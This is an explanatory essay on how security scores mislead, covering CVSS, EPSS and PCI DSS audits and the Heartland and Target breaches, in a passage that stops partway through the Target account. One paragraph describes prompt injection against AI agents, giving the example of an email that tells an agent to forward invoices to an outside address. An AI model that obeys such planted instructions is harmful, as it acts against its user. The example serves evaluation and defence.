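# Security scores that misled, and what they imply for scoring the safety of AI agents

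## What a security score claims, and why the claim is hard to test

A security score is a number, grade or certificate that sums up how well a computer system, product or organisation can withstand attack. Security teams use severity scores for software flaws, chiefly the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to decide which flaws to fix first. Buyers compare suppliers by rating or audit result. Insurers consult ratings when deciding whom to cover and what to charge, and a company about to deploy an AI system wants a figure showing that it is safe enough to run. *Directions in Security Metrics Research* (Jansen, 2009), a review for the US standards agency NIST, listed resource allocation and the choice of products and services among the main uses of such metrics, but found relatively few reports of metrics that had proved useful in practice.

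All these decisions treat the score as a forecast. A buyer who prefers a supplier with an A to one with a C expects the A supplier to suffer fewer breaches. But the grade is based on other information, perhaps a questionnaire or a scan of the supplier's website, and only evidence can show whether suppliers with better grades suffer fewer breaches.

### Three kinds of measure

An assessor can score a door lock by counting its pins, testing the hardness of its steel, checking how far the bolt reaches into the frame, and adding up points. The total is an attribute-based measure, a score computed from a system's features without attacking the system. For a computer system, these features are its controls, settings and known flaws, which together describe its security posture, the state of its defences.

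The assessor can instead time how long the lock holds against a locksmith with picks and a drill. This is an attack-based measure, computed from what happens when someone attacks the system. Or the assessor can use burglary reports to compare homes that have this lock with similar homes that have another. A score fitted to or checked against real events is an outcome-based measure.

Each approach has a weakness. Points for hard steel may reward a feature that no burglar ever tests. The locksmith's ten minutes depend on the locksmith as well as the lock. Burglary reports come closest to what the householder cares about, but they arrive late and mix the effect of the lock with those of the windows, the street and the value of what is inside.

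People have measured computer security by attacking systems since at least the 1990s. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which Erland Jonsson and a co-author at Chalmers University in Sweden had students try to break into a system. Their hypothesis was that a more secure system takes more effort to breach. The times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under such a distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have been trying. The four-hour figure applies to those students attacking that system, and a professional intruder might need far less time.

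The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that the harms caused by insecurity, from stolen money to compromised national security information, are the outcome metrics that matter most to policymakers. In the talk *Mostly sunny with a chance of cyber*, NIST researcher Flater (2016) contrasts effort with outcome, saying that the security industry sees progress when attacks have to become more complex, while the target sees none until successful attacks become rarer.

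### Terms for judging a score

Validity is how closely a score tracks what people use it to judge. A lock grade is valid for burglary if homes with better-graded locks suffer fewer burglaries. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. If one inspector gives a lock an A and another gives it a C, the grading is unreliable. Jansen asks for agreement both between different competent evaluators and between two assessments by the same evaluators, and notes that penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, sometimes fail this requirement because they depend so much on the tester's talent. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, inspectors who graded locks by colour would agree with each other, but their grades would not show which homes were less likely to be burgled.

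An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. NIST's *Metrics and Measures* uses the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example: diamond, at 10, is four times as hard as corundum, at 9, but only six times as hard as topaz, at 8. One step on the scale can be a large difference or a small one, so sums and averages of its values have no clear meaning.

The base rate is how common an event is in the whole population. If attackers exploit 10 flaws in every 1,000, an alarm that flags 9 of those 10 and a tenth of the other 990 will be wrong 99 times out of 108. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a security team paid by the number of flaws it closes will close the easy ones.

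AI agents are the newest systems to be given security scores. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Its characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise new emails, and one email might contain a line telling the agent to forward every invoice to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and it may act on either. All three kinds of measure apply to agents too. An assessor can list the agent's tools and permissions, attack it with injected instructions and count the successes, or collect reports of real incidents.

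### Why one flaw can undo a measurement

Engineers rate bridges by the load they can carry and safes by how long they will resist attack under given conditions. In 2006 Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist then at Columbia University, reluctantly concluded that software could not be rated this way because it is too brittle. A thicker safe wall takes longer to drill, but anyone who finds one exploitable bug in a program can defeat it, however sound the rest of the code is. This applies to security software too, since it has bugs like any other software.

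Adding layers of defence does not solve the measurement problem, because each layer is also brittle and is exposed once an attacker breaks the one outside it. The attacker can often buy a copy of the product and probe each layer offline, at leisure. The effort therefore only adds up, so if each of *n* layers takes effort *c* to break, the whole defence takes *n* × *c*. Bellovin wanted defences whose difficulties multiply, so that the effort grows like *c* to the power *n*.

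A combination lock with three ten-digit dials illustrates the gap. If it opens only when all three dials are right and gives no other feedback, a thief faces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 settings. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries. Bellovin argues that software layers are like the clicking dials, and because each layer takes little effort to break, the total effort stays small.

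Bellovin considered randomising the layout of a program's memory, which makes one family of attacks harder, but the attacker can switch to another, such as slipping database commands into an ordinary web form. He also considered software that detects intrusions and repairs itself. It might stop an attacker if it repaired each layer before the next was breached, but research on such software was at an early stage. He accepted that one could estimate how likely a program is to contain flaws, for instance from the effort spent auditing its code, but such an estimate does not measure how strong an attack the program can withstand.

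Flater reached a similar view by comparing security with weather. Forecasters can miss small details and still predict a hurricane, because features too small for radar to detect have small effects. In computer systems, small details can have large effects. One of Flater's examples is a processor instruction that Intel implemented slightly differently from AMD. The difference was documented but overlooked, and it let attackers break out of a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and take over the machine hosting it.

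The problem has persisted since 2006. The US National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) contrasts computer systems with a rope, whose strength engineers can both predict from a model and test directly, and finds few predictive security metrics that are reliable, quantifiable and repeatable. It also reports that there is no comprehensive science of safe composition, meaning rules for inferring the security of a whole system from judgments about its parts. Some particular properties are exceptions. For example, components written in a type-safe language, which prevents a program from treating one type of data as another, combine into a type-safe system. Bellovin's pessimism is therefore more justified for overall strength than for every individual property. Researchers can also still count how often attackers break into systems of a given kind, because that requires no figure for strength.

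Even counts can be hard to interpret. Jansen gives the example of antivirus software that starts to detect more viruses. Attackers may have become more active, the software may have improved, or another defence may have started to let more viruses through. A fall in detections is just as ambiguous. A favourable first assessment also tends to look worse later, as people learn of weaknesses that nobody had imagined at the time of the assessment.

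### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that the difficulty is logical and that better tools would not remove it. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but the lack of one does not show that it is secure, since the attack may not have come yet.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this asymmetry to show that no observation can refute the claim that a security control is necessary. To call a control such as long passwords necessary is to claim that every system that will avoid bad outcomes has it. Refuting this would require a system that lacks the control and will still avoid bad outcomes. But nobody can ever observe that a system will avoid them, because that depends on its whole future. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but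 a believer in long passwords can always answer that Herley has been lucky so far.

To claim that a control is sufficient is to claim that everything in *X* lies in *Y*. One breached system that had the control refutes this, as when attackers breach a company that has passed the payment card industry's security audit (PCI DSS). The usual response to such a breach is to add requirements. No observation can justify removing one, so the list only grows. Herley's example of the result is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts with random passwords of 40 bits each, a user would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

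A more modest claim, that a control improves security without being necessary, looks easier to test. One compares people who use the control with people who do not. If the users fare better, the claim stands. If the two groups fare alike, however, defenders of the control still have three replies, and Herley grants that each can be correct:

- The control may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
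- Attackers adapt. They may be ignoring a weakness only because an easier route is open for now.
- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it strikes one user in a million per year, and the control halves the risk, then a year's observation of ten million users with the control and ten million without it would yield about five victims against ten, a gap that chance alone would often produce.

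Defining security as something measurable, such as the number of guesses a password withstands, does not help either. We can then prove that some passwords are more secure than others, but the proof has no bearing on whether accounts with those passwords suffer fewer break-ins.

Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions in which a control should make a visible difference. For example, when ships sink, passengers with lifeboats should survive more often than those without, and if they don't, lifeboats don't work. A time limit also makes a claim testable, because the impossibility result applies only to predictions without one. For example, the prediction that suppliers with a C will suffer more breaches in the next twelve months than suppliers with an A can turn out false. Outcome-based measures take this form, which is their main advantage over a checklist.

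In practice, security guidance has sometimes dropped rules as well as added them. The National Academies report that experts long held that passwords should be complex and change often, until empirical studies showed that longer passphrases could be both memorable and secure, and NIST improved its guidance. Herley's result is about what could logically refute a claim that a measure is necessary, and institutions can drop a rule on weaker grounds, including the burden it puts on users.

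### Whether useful numbers have to be correct

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work published between 1981 and 2008 that tried to represent security in numbers. Verendel sorted the methods by the aspect of security they addressed, what they quantified, what they assumed and how researchers had validated them, and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and from reliability theory, the study of how machines fail, along with assumptions that had little empirical support in working computer systems. They had rarely compared their methods with one another or with data. Verendel used "weak hypothesis" to mean one that lacks empirical support, and left open whether better work could supply it.

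In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a blog post about the paper, Adam Shostack objected to the hypothesis it tested, that quantitative information can "correctly" represent security. Shostack would equally dispute that health can be correctly represented, yet much about health can be usefully measured. A number can help people do better without correctly representing the whole. Shostack therefore proposed narrower hypotheses, for example that quantification can make the confidentiality of information less bad.

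The comparison with health is apt, but it shows how much work remains. Blood pressure is useful because doctors followed large groups of patients for years and found that those with high readings had more strokes and heart attacks. Verendel found that measures of security mostly lacked such evidence. "Russell", a commenter on Shostack's post, had asked researchers why, and reported that they had to choose a method their field already accepted, had to simplify the model to make it solvable, or left the empirical tests to someone else. Another commenter, "Cormac", predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. The National Academies' 2025 verdict suggests that this prediction was about right.

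Evidence from outcomes takes years to gather, so a faster way to weed out bad scores would be useful. In *Bad security metrics*, Flater (2018) proposed using basic measurement theory to dismiss intrinsically weak metrics quickly, before an organisation has spent much money on them, and to strengthen the rest until they offer moderate but verifiable value. Flater, Black and colleagues (2016) set out the theory in *A Rational Foundation for Software Metrology*. They hold that the attributes people most want to measure in software are qualities, not quantities. Five kilograms is five times a standard unit, but vulnerability has no unit, so in most cases it makes no sense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another. In the 2016 talk, Flater applied the same reasoning to counts of known flaws. He argued that two flaws do not make a program twice as vulnerable as one does, and that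 any count above zero is a reason to fix the program.

Such a check can work without any data on breaches. Evaluators commonly rate controls as low, medium or high and then convert the ratings to 1, 2 and 3, a habit that Jansen also describes. Suppose system A rates high, high and low on three controls, while system B rates medium on all three. A ranks higher, with an average of 2.33 against B's 2. But the ratings give only an order, and the numbers 1, 5 and 6 preserve that order equally well. With those numbers, A averages 4.33 and B averages 5, so B ranks higher. The evaluators learned nothing new about either system, so the original ranking came from the choice of numbers.

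This check has limits. The division into scale types comes from a 1946 article by the psychologist Stanley Stevens, and Flater and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial. A formula that breaks the rules may still predict breaches, much as average school grades can predict later results although grades are ordinal. If a score fails the check, its arithmetic gives no reason to trust it, so any trust must come from data. Experiments can also turn an ordinal reading into a proper quantity. NIST gives the example of an uncalibrated thermometer whose readout rises unevenly with temperature but can be converted into kelvins. The equivalent experiment for a security score is to compare grades with the breaches that followed to find how much risk each step in the grade represents.

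## CVSS: severity scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm a successful attack would do. It is an attribute-based measure, computed from the answers to a fixed set of questions about the flaw. A working group for a US government advisory council presented the first version in 2004. FIRST, a global association of security incident response teams, has maintained the system since 2005. AIVSS, a newer scheme for scoring AI agents, builds on CVSS.

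Publicly listed flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. For years, NIST's US National Vulnerability Database published a CVSS score beside each number. That score is normally the base score, which covers only the properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere. In version 3.1, released in 2019, users can adjust it by answering temporal questions, such as whether a patch exists, and environmental questions about their own systems.

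### Computing a base score

Suppose an attacker can use a flaw over the internet, without an account and without tricking anyone into clicking, and gain complete control of the program. The scorer answers eight questions about the flaw and joins the abbreviated answers into a string called a vector. This flaw's vector starts with AV:N, for a "network" attack vector, and AC:L, for "low" attack complexity, and the table below gives the other six answers. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) examined 73,446 scored flaws from the US database. This vector was the most common, accounting for more than one flaw in eight.

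| Question | Answer in this example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): from where can the attacker strike? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC): does the attack need special preparation? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR): what access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI): must a victim do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S): does the harm cross a security boundary? | Unchanged | selects the equation |
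| Confidentiality (C): how much secrecy is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I): how much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability (A): how much stops working? | High | 0.56 |

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the equations. The first step combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

With scope unchanged, the scorer multiplies this by 6.42, which gives an impact of 5.87. The next step is exploitability:

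8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two add up to 9.76. The scorer caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, so the flaw scores 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium" and 0.1 to 3.9 "low".

Changing one answer can move a flaw into another severity band. If a victim has to click on something, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, so the flaw is rated high instead of critical. If the harm crosses a security boundary, a different equation applies, and one of its terms is raised to the fifteenth power.

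These constants came from curve fitting. According to Mell and colleagues, members of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS took a set of real flaws, wrote a vector for each and labelled its severity by judgment. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would fall in the matching severity bands. None of the equations they tried fitted every label, so the specification allows for an error of up to 0.5 points.

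### The case against the formula

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made the best-known critique of CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). They objected that FIRST had justified neither the formula nor the numbers that go into it. The answers to the CVSS questions are ordinal, so needing "low" privileges is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than needing none, but nothing establishes how much bigger. The formula still turns these answers into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, which they likened to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

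With scope unchanged, an attack loses 27% of its exploitability if it needs a victim's click. It loses the same amount if it needs an ordinary user account or works only from the local network, because in each case 0.62 replaces 0.85. No evidence shows that these obstacles deter attackers equally. The formula also weighs the three kinds of harm equally. A flaw that exposes all of a system's data and a flaw that shuts the system down both score 7.5 if the other answers match those in the example. Art Manion, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, gave a counterexample in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. He said the operator of a safety-critical device would much rather lose some secrets than have the device stop.

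Mell, Spring and colleagues later tested whether the equation at least reproduces its maintainers' opinions. Twelve experts from the FIRST group compared 66 vectors in pairs, judging which was more severe and whether the gap was large. The vectors cover 90% of the flaws in the sample. The researchers merged the judgments by vote and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that agreed with all the merged judgments. CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average, and 65 of the 66 vectors were in the right severity band.

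The paper concedes that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but argues that this does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the maintainers being right about severity, because the study compared their formula only with their own opinions, not with data on attacks. The study also didn't check the roughly 2,430 rarer vectors that the experts had not compared.

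FIRST dropped the equation in version 4.0, released in 2023. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the designers sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups. Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and the designers used these comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts also decided where in the ranking each severity band should begin. The designers then spread the groups in each band across that band's scores, so the critical groups, for example, share the scores from 9.0 to 10.0. Within each group, a small adjustment changes the score whenever an answer changes.

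This resolves much of the objection about arithmetic, because the scores now start from a ranking instead of invented quantities. But the ranking is still expert opinion, and version 3 remained more widely used in 2025.

### Severity used as risk

Critics also complain that people treat CVSS scores as measures of risk, whichever version they use. Severity describes what an attack could do, while the risk to an organisation also depends on whether anyone is attacking, whether the organisation runs the affected software and what that software protects. Manion said that many people take the base score, stop thinking and treat it as a risk assessment. Adjusting the base score for patches and local defences usually lowers it, because it describes a technical worst case, but few users make the adjustment. Some rules also use the unadjusted score. The payment card industry, for example, fails a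 merchant's system for any flaw that scores 4.0 or more.

Defenders of CVSS say that its designers never meant the base score to be used alone. Jerry Gamblin, who leads vulnerability research at Cisco, told CyberScoop that most of the trouble comes from treating CVSS as a complete solution rather than one tool among many. A reply to the 2018 paper, posted to the Dailydave mailing list in the thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), called the misuse a basic failure of vulnerability management, not a fault of CVSS. Manion agreed that the documentation is clear on this point.

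The defence is correct about the design, but adjusting a score takes local knowledge and labour for every flaw, and organisations face tens of thousands of new flaws a year. They often have only the free base score, so it matters how well that score works without adjustment.

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the CVSS score with a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an action: defer, fix at the next scheduled maintenance, fix sooner than usual or fix immediately. The paper named this approach Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) and presented it as a hypothesis to test, with separate trees for organisations that write patches and those that install them.

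One of their arguments for dropping numbers was that CVSS scores are accurate only to within 0.5 points, so a score of 8.9 has a 40% chance of really being critical. Mell and colleagues later explained that the 0.5 is instead the furthest that any hand-labelled flaw fell outside its intended band. The worry about borderline scores is still justified, because people disagree about the answers that go into the formula.

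### Whether two people give the same score

Under the specification, scores should not depend on who assigns them. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each rated four of eight flaws. The researchers chose common types of flaw and concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope, the three questions that experienced scorers had told them cause the most arguments.

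One was a flaw in the Chrome browser that an attacker can use by luring someone to a malicious web page. About 70% of participants said the attack comes over the network, and 30% said it is local, since the malicious code runs on the victim's own machine. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 60% said local and 40% said network. One participant wrote of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws in the study, and their level of agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete.

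Such disagreements change the score. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did so. The guidance also says that the scope changes, because the flaw is in the website and the harm is in the browser. A typical flaw of this kind, with partial loss of confidentiality and integrity, scores 6.1 under the official answers. A scorer who disagrees only about scope gets 5.4, one who disagrees only about user interaction gets 7.2, and one who disagrees about both gets 6.5. Of these scores, only 7.2 is rated high, so an organisation that fixes only flaws scored 7.0 or above would patch the flaw if its scorer gave it 7.2, but not if its scorer gave it any of the others.

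Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of the 59, 68% gave at least one repeated flaw a different severity from the first time, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed severity band. These figures probably overstate how often scorers change their minds about an ordinary flaw, because the researchers had picked flaws on which people had disagreed in the first round. Two of the four were also the absence of a precaution, which some participants did not consider a flaw at all. The figures still show that much of the disagreement does not come from settled differences of opinion between scorers, since the same person often rated the same description differently.

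Years of using CVSS did not measurably help participants give the official answer, but consulting the documentation while scoring did. Thirty percent of participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector only to lower the total to a level that seemed right. Scoring this way uses the formula to record an opinion already formed. Most participants knew that scores differ between people but still found CVSS useful, mainly as a common language for telling others how serious a flaw is.

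Official scorers disagree too. *CVSS is dead to us*, a post on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a flaw in curl that the project's security team rated low because an attack needed an unusual set of circumstances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave the same flaw 9.1. The curl team knew the code better, though software makers may have reasons to play down their own flaws.

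### Whether attackers use the flaws with high scores

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci used a method from medicine to compare CVSS scores with real attacks in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing how many people smoked among patients with the disease and among similar patients without it. Allodi and Massacci replaced the cancer patients with exploited flaws, meaning flaws that attackers have used, and replaced smoking with a high CVSS score. If the score is a good guide to risk, high scores should be much more common among exploited flaws than among otherwise similar flaws that attackers left alone.

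They used four datasets:

- 49,599 flaws published in the US National Vulnerability Database
- 8,122 flaws for which someone had published exploit code, a working demonstration of an attack
- 103 flaws that criminals could attack with exploit kits, ready-made tools sold on black markets
- 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks.

Dividing the last figure by the first gives a base rate of 2.6%, so attackers were known to have used about one in 39 published flaws. A good patching rule has to pick out those flaws. Allodi and Massacci found that fixing flaws because they had high CVSS scores was equivalent to choosing them at random.

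Public exploit code was a significantly better guide than the CVSS score, and fixing flaws that appeared in black-market kits gave the largest reduction in risk. But even if all 1,277 exploited flaws had public exploit code, at least 84% of the 8,122 flaws with such code would have no recorded attack. The 103 flaws in kits make up at most 8% of the exploited ones, so an organisation that fixed only those would leave most exploited flaws open, although a few popular flaws can account for a large share of attacks.

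Herley's point that attackers adapt applies here too. If organisations patch high-scoring flaws first, attackers may turn to others, which would make a useful score look useless in the data. The case-control method can't rule this out. Symantec's records also cover only the attacks that its products could recognise, and the scores came from version 2 of CVSS. Later data on version 3 and other sources of attacks are only slightly more favourable to the score.

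### Predicting exploitation instead of rating severity

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which a second FIRST group oversees, is an outcome-based measure that estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its makers train a statistical model on records of past exploitation, using inputs such as the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions and published exploit code. EPSS also uses the CVSS vector, which records the answers to the CVSS questions, but not the CVSS formula. The first version had 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet, while the third used about 1,500. The model produces new scores every day.

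*Introducing EPSS v4*, a 2025 announcement by Empirical Security, which develops the EPSS model, compares the model with the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS. The comparison uses three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers went on to exploit within 30 days.

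Among about 239,000 flaws, the CVSS rule required an effort of 50.7% for a coverage of 74.6%, at an efficiency of about 6%. With the EPSS threshold set for similar coverage, effort fell to 6% and efficiency rose to 47%. Converted into approximate counts, the comparison looks like this:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited in the next 30 days | Not exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 121,000 | 7,300 | 114,000 |
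| EPSS at similar coverage | 14,300 | 6,700 | 7,600 |

The published percentages are rounded, which may account for much of the gap between 7,300 and 6,700. The difference in wasted work is too large for rounding to explain. It matters because organisations fix a median of 15% of their open flaws in a month, according to Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*. A team with that capacity cannot follow a rule that marks half of all flaws as urgent.

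Fixing a random 50.7% of flaws would catch about 50.7% of the exploited ones. The CVSS rule caught 74.6%, about one and a half times as many. So a high score does help somewhat to predict exploitation, contrary to what Allodi and Massacci found with older scores and matched flaws. EPSS caught about twelve times as many exploited flaws as a random choice of the same size would.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the release of version 5 for June 15, 2026. It reports a test on data from May 4 in which models score higher for ranking exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

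Empirical Security supplied all these figures for its own product, and it sells support to organisations that depend on EPSS. The data behind the model are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests, but they can download the daily scores and compare them with other records of exploitation.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a score from a neural network that reads descriptions of flaws. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. CVSS gave so many flaws the same score that its top 20, with ties included, contained 198 flaws. Some disagreement is natural because the systems measure different things, but an organisation that switched from one to another would patch a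 largely different set of flaws first.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CVSS gave twelve of the thirteen a score of 7 or more. EPSS gave nine of them less than a 10% chance of exploitation and had no score for three. The researchers then checked all 1,226 flaws in the catalogue and found that fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before CISA added them. They concluded that EPSS alone is an unreliable predictor.

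That conclusion is partly fair. An organisation that waited for EPSS to reach 50% would have been too late for most of the catalogue. But a forecast of a rare event can be useful at much lower values. If attackers use one flaw in 40, a flaw with a 20% chance is eight times as likely to be exploited as the average one and belongs near the top of the list. Another 22% of the flaws in the catalogue had no EPSS score before CISA listed them, and no model can score a flaw that nobody has published. CVSS's success with the thirteen flaws is also less impressive than it looks, because it placed more than half of all 600 in the same range.

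### More flaws, fewer official scores

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the US database because it could not keep up with submissions (NIST, 2026). These rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than ever, but still fell behind. It now gives priority to flaws that could have widespread effects and lists the rest without immediate analysis. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has provided one. Users can still ask NIST for a score, but for many flaws the only one available now comes from the submitter, often the maker of the software, which matters because scorers disagree so much.

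AI tools have added to the number of reported flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported 45,207 new flaws in the US database between January and July 27, a pace that would roughly double the total for 2025. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company attributed the surge to AI.

The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of known exploited flaws grew by 10%. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was about the same, at 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. These rates may rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces long after a flaw becomes public, and several of the main AI tools for finding flaws began operating only in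 April or May. Attackers have also become quicker, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck's 1.4% is well below the rate of about 2.5% implied by the random-guess score for EPSS version 5. The two organisations count different things. VulnCheck logged 495 flaws as known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The makers of EPSS reported exploitation activity against about 12,000 flaws every month, based on malware, detections by security software and other sources. If a program keeps probing the internet for a ten-year-old flaw, that flaw is included in the monthly count every month, but only once in a list of newly confirmed cases.

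The definition of "exploited" changes how good a score looks. In the version 4 comparison, the rule of fixing every flaw scored 7 or higher caught about 75% of exploited flaws and also flagged about 50% of the others. Suppose both percentages stay the same under any definition. At a base rate of 1 in 40, a batch of 1,000 flaws contains 25 exploited ones, and the rule catches 19 of them by flagging about 500 flaws, an efficiency of just under 4%. At VulnCheck's rate, the batch contains 14 exploited flaws, and the rule catches only 10 of them while still flagging about 500, an efficiency of 2%.

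## PCI DSS: companies that passed the audit and were breached

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits payment card data, including online shops, payment processors and banks. It dates from 2004, and a council founded by Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB has maintained it since 2006. A shop has to prove its compliance to its acquirer, the bank that receives card payments on its behalf, or risk losing its account.

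A PCI DSS assessment gives a company a pass or a fail, unlike CVSS, which gives a flaw a number. The result is mainly an attribute-based measure because most of the work is checking controls and looking for known flaws, although the standard also calls for penetration tests.

### What assessors and scanners check

The standard has 12 broad requirements, on matters such as firewalls, passwords, malware and staff access. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, counted 851 separate controls under them in the 2016 version. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe three ways of checking a company:

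- **On-site audit.** An assessor from a firm approved by the council examines network and database settings, checks that software has its patches and interviews employees. Companies with more than six million card transactions a year need this audit, and some with between one and six million do too.
- **External scan.** Every three months, an approved scanning firm probes the company's systems over the internet. Merchants of every size need this.
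- **Questionnaire.** The company answers multiple-choice questions about its own security.

Most online merchants are too small to need an audit, so their certification depends on the scan and the questionnaire. The most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them, so the bank has to trust the merchant on the other 309.

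A scan fails if it finds a flaw with a CVSS severity score of 4.0 or more, or a fault that the scanning guidelines treat as an automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet can reach. A small difference in score can therefore decide whether a server passes. In 2019, a server could pass if it still supported TLS 1.0, an outdated encryption protocol, because that flaw scored 3.7, but not if it answered a debugging command called TRACE, which scored 4.3.

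### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month for about 250,000 merchants. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) summarises a workshop at which the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, explained the breach. In late 2007, intruders entered Heartland's corporate network through a web form that was about eight years old. The form was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the system runs them. The intruders spent almost six months working their way into the separate network that processed payments, evading several antivirus programs. They then installed a sniffer, a program that copies data as it passes through a network.

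The intruders began recording card data in May 2008, according to *Lessons from the Data Breach at Heartland*, a 2009 article that also cites an estimate of up to 100 million compromised cards. Visa and Mastercard's monitoring, not Heartland's, revealed the theft, which Heartland announced on January 20, 2009.

Assessors certified Heartland as compliant several times while the flawed form was in use, and Carr said the company was certified at the time of the breach. The standard covers this type of flaw, SQL injection, under Requirement 6.5 in the version that Rahaman and colleagues worked with, and a scanning firm that finds it must refuse to certify the site. But the standard concentrates on the part of the network that holds card data, and Heartland's form led into the corporate network. Carr advised other companies to give their auditors enough scope to spot a route from one network into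 another.

The flaw was also hard to find. Heartland's annual internal and external audits and its continuous monitoring had all missed it, and specialists who already knew of the breach took six weeks to identify the cause. Carr called compliance a minimum standard that most companies exceed. But SAP's *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009) reports, citing the chief executive, that Heartland had been relying on its passing audit.

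### Target

The US retailer Target was certified as PCI DSS compliant in September 2013, and attackers entered its network on November 12. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and the work of security companies. The attackers first used infected emails to steal a login to Target's network from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. They reportedly did so at least two months before the breach, so they may already have had the login when Target passed its assessment.

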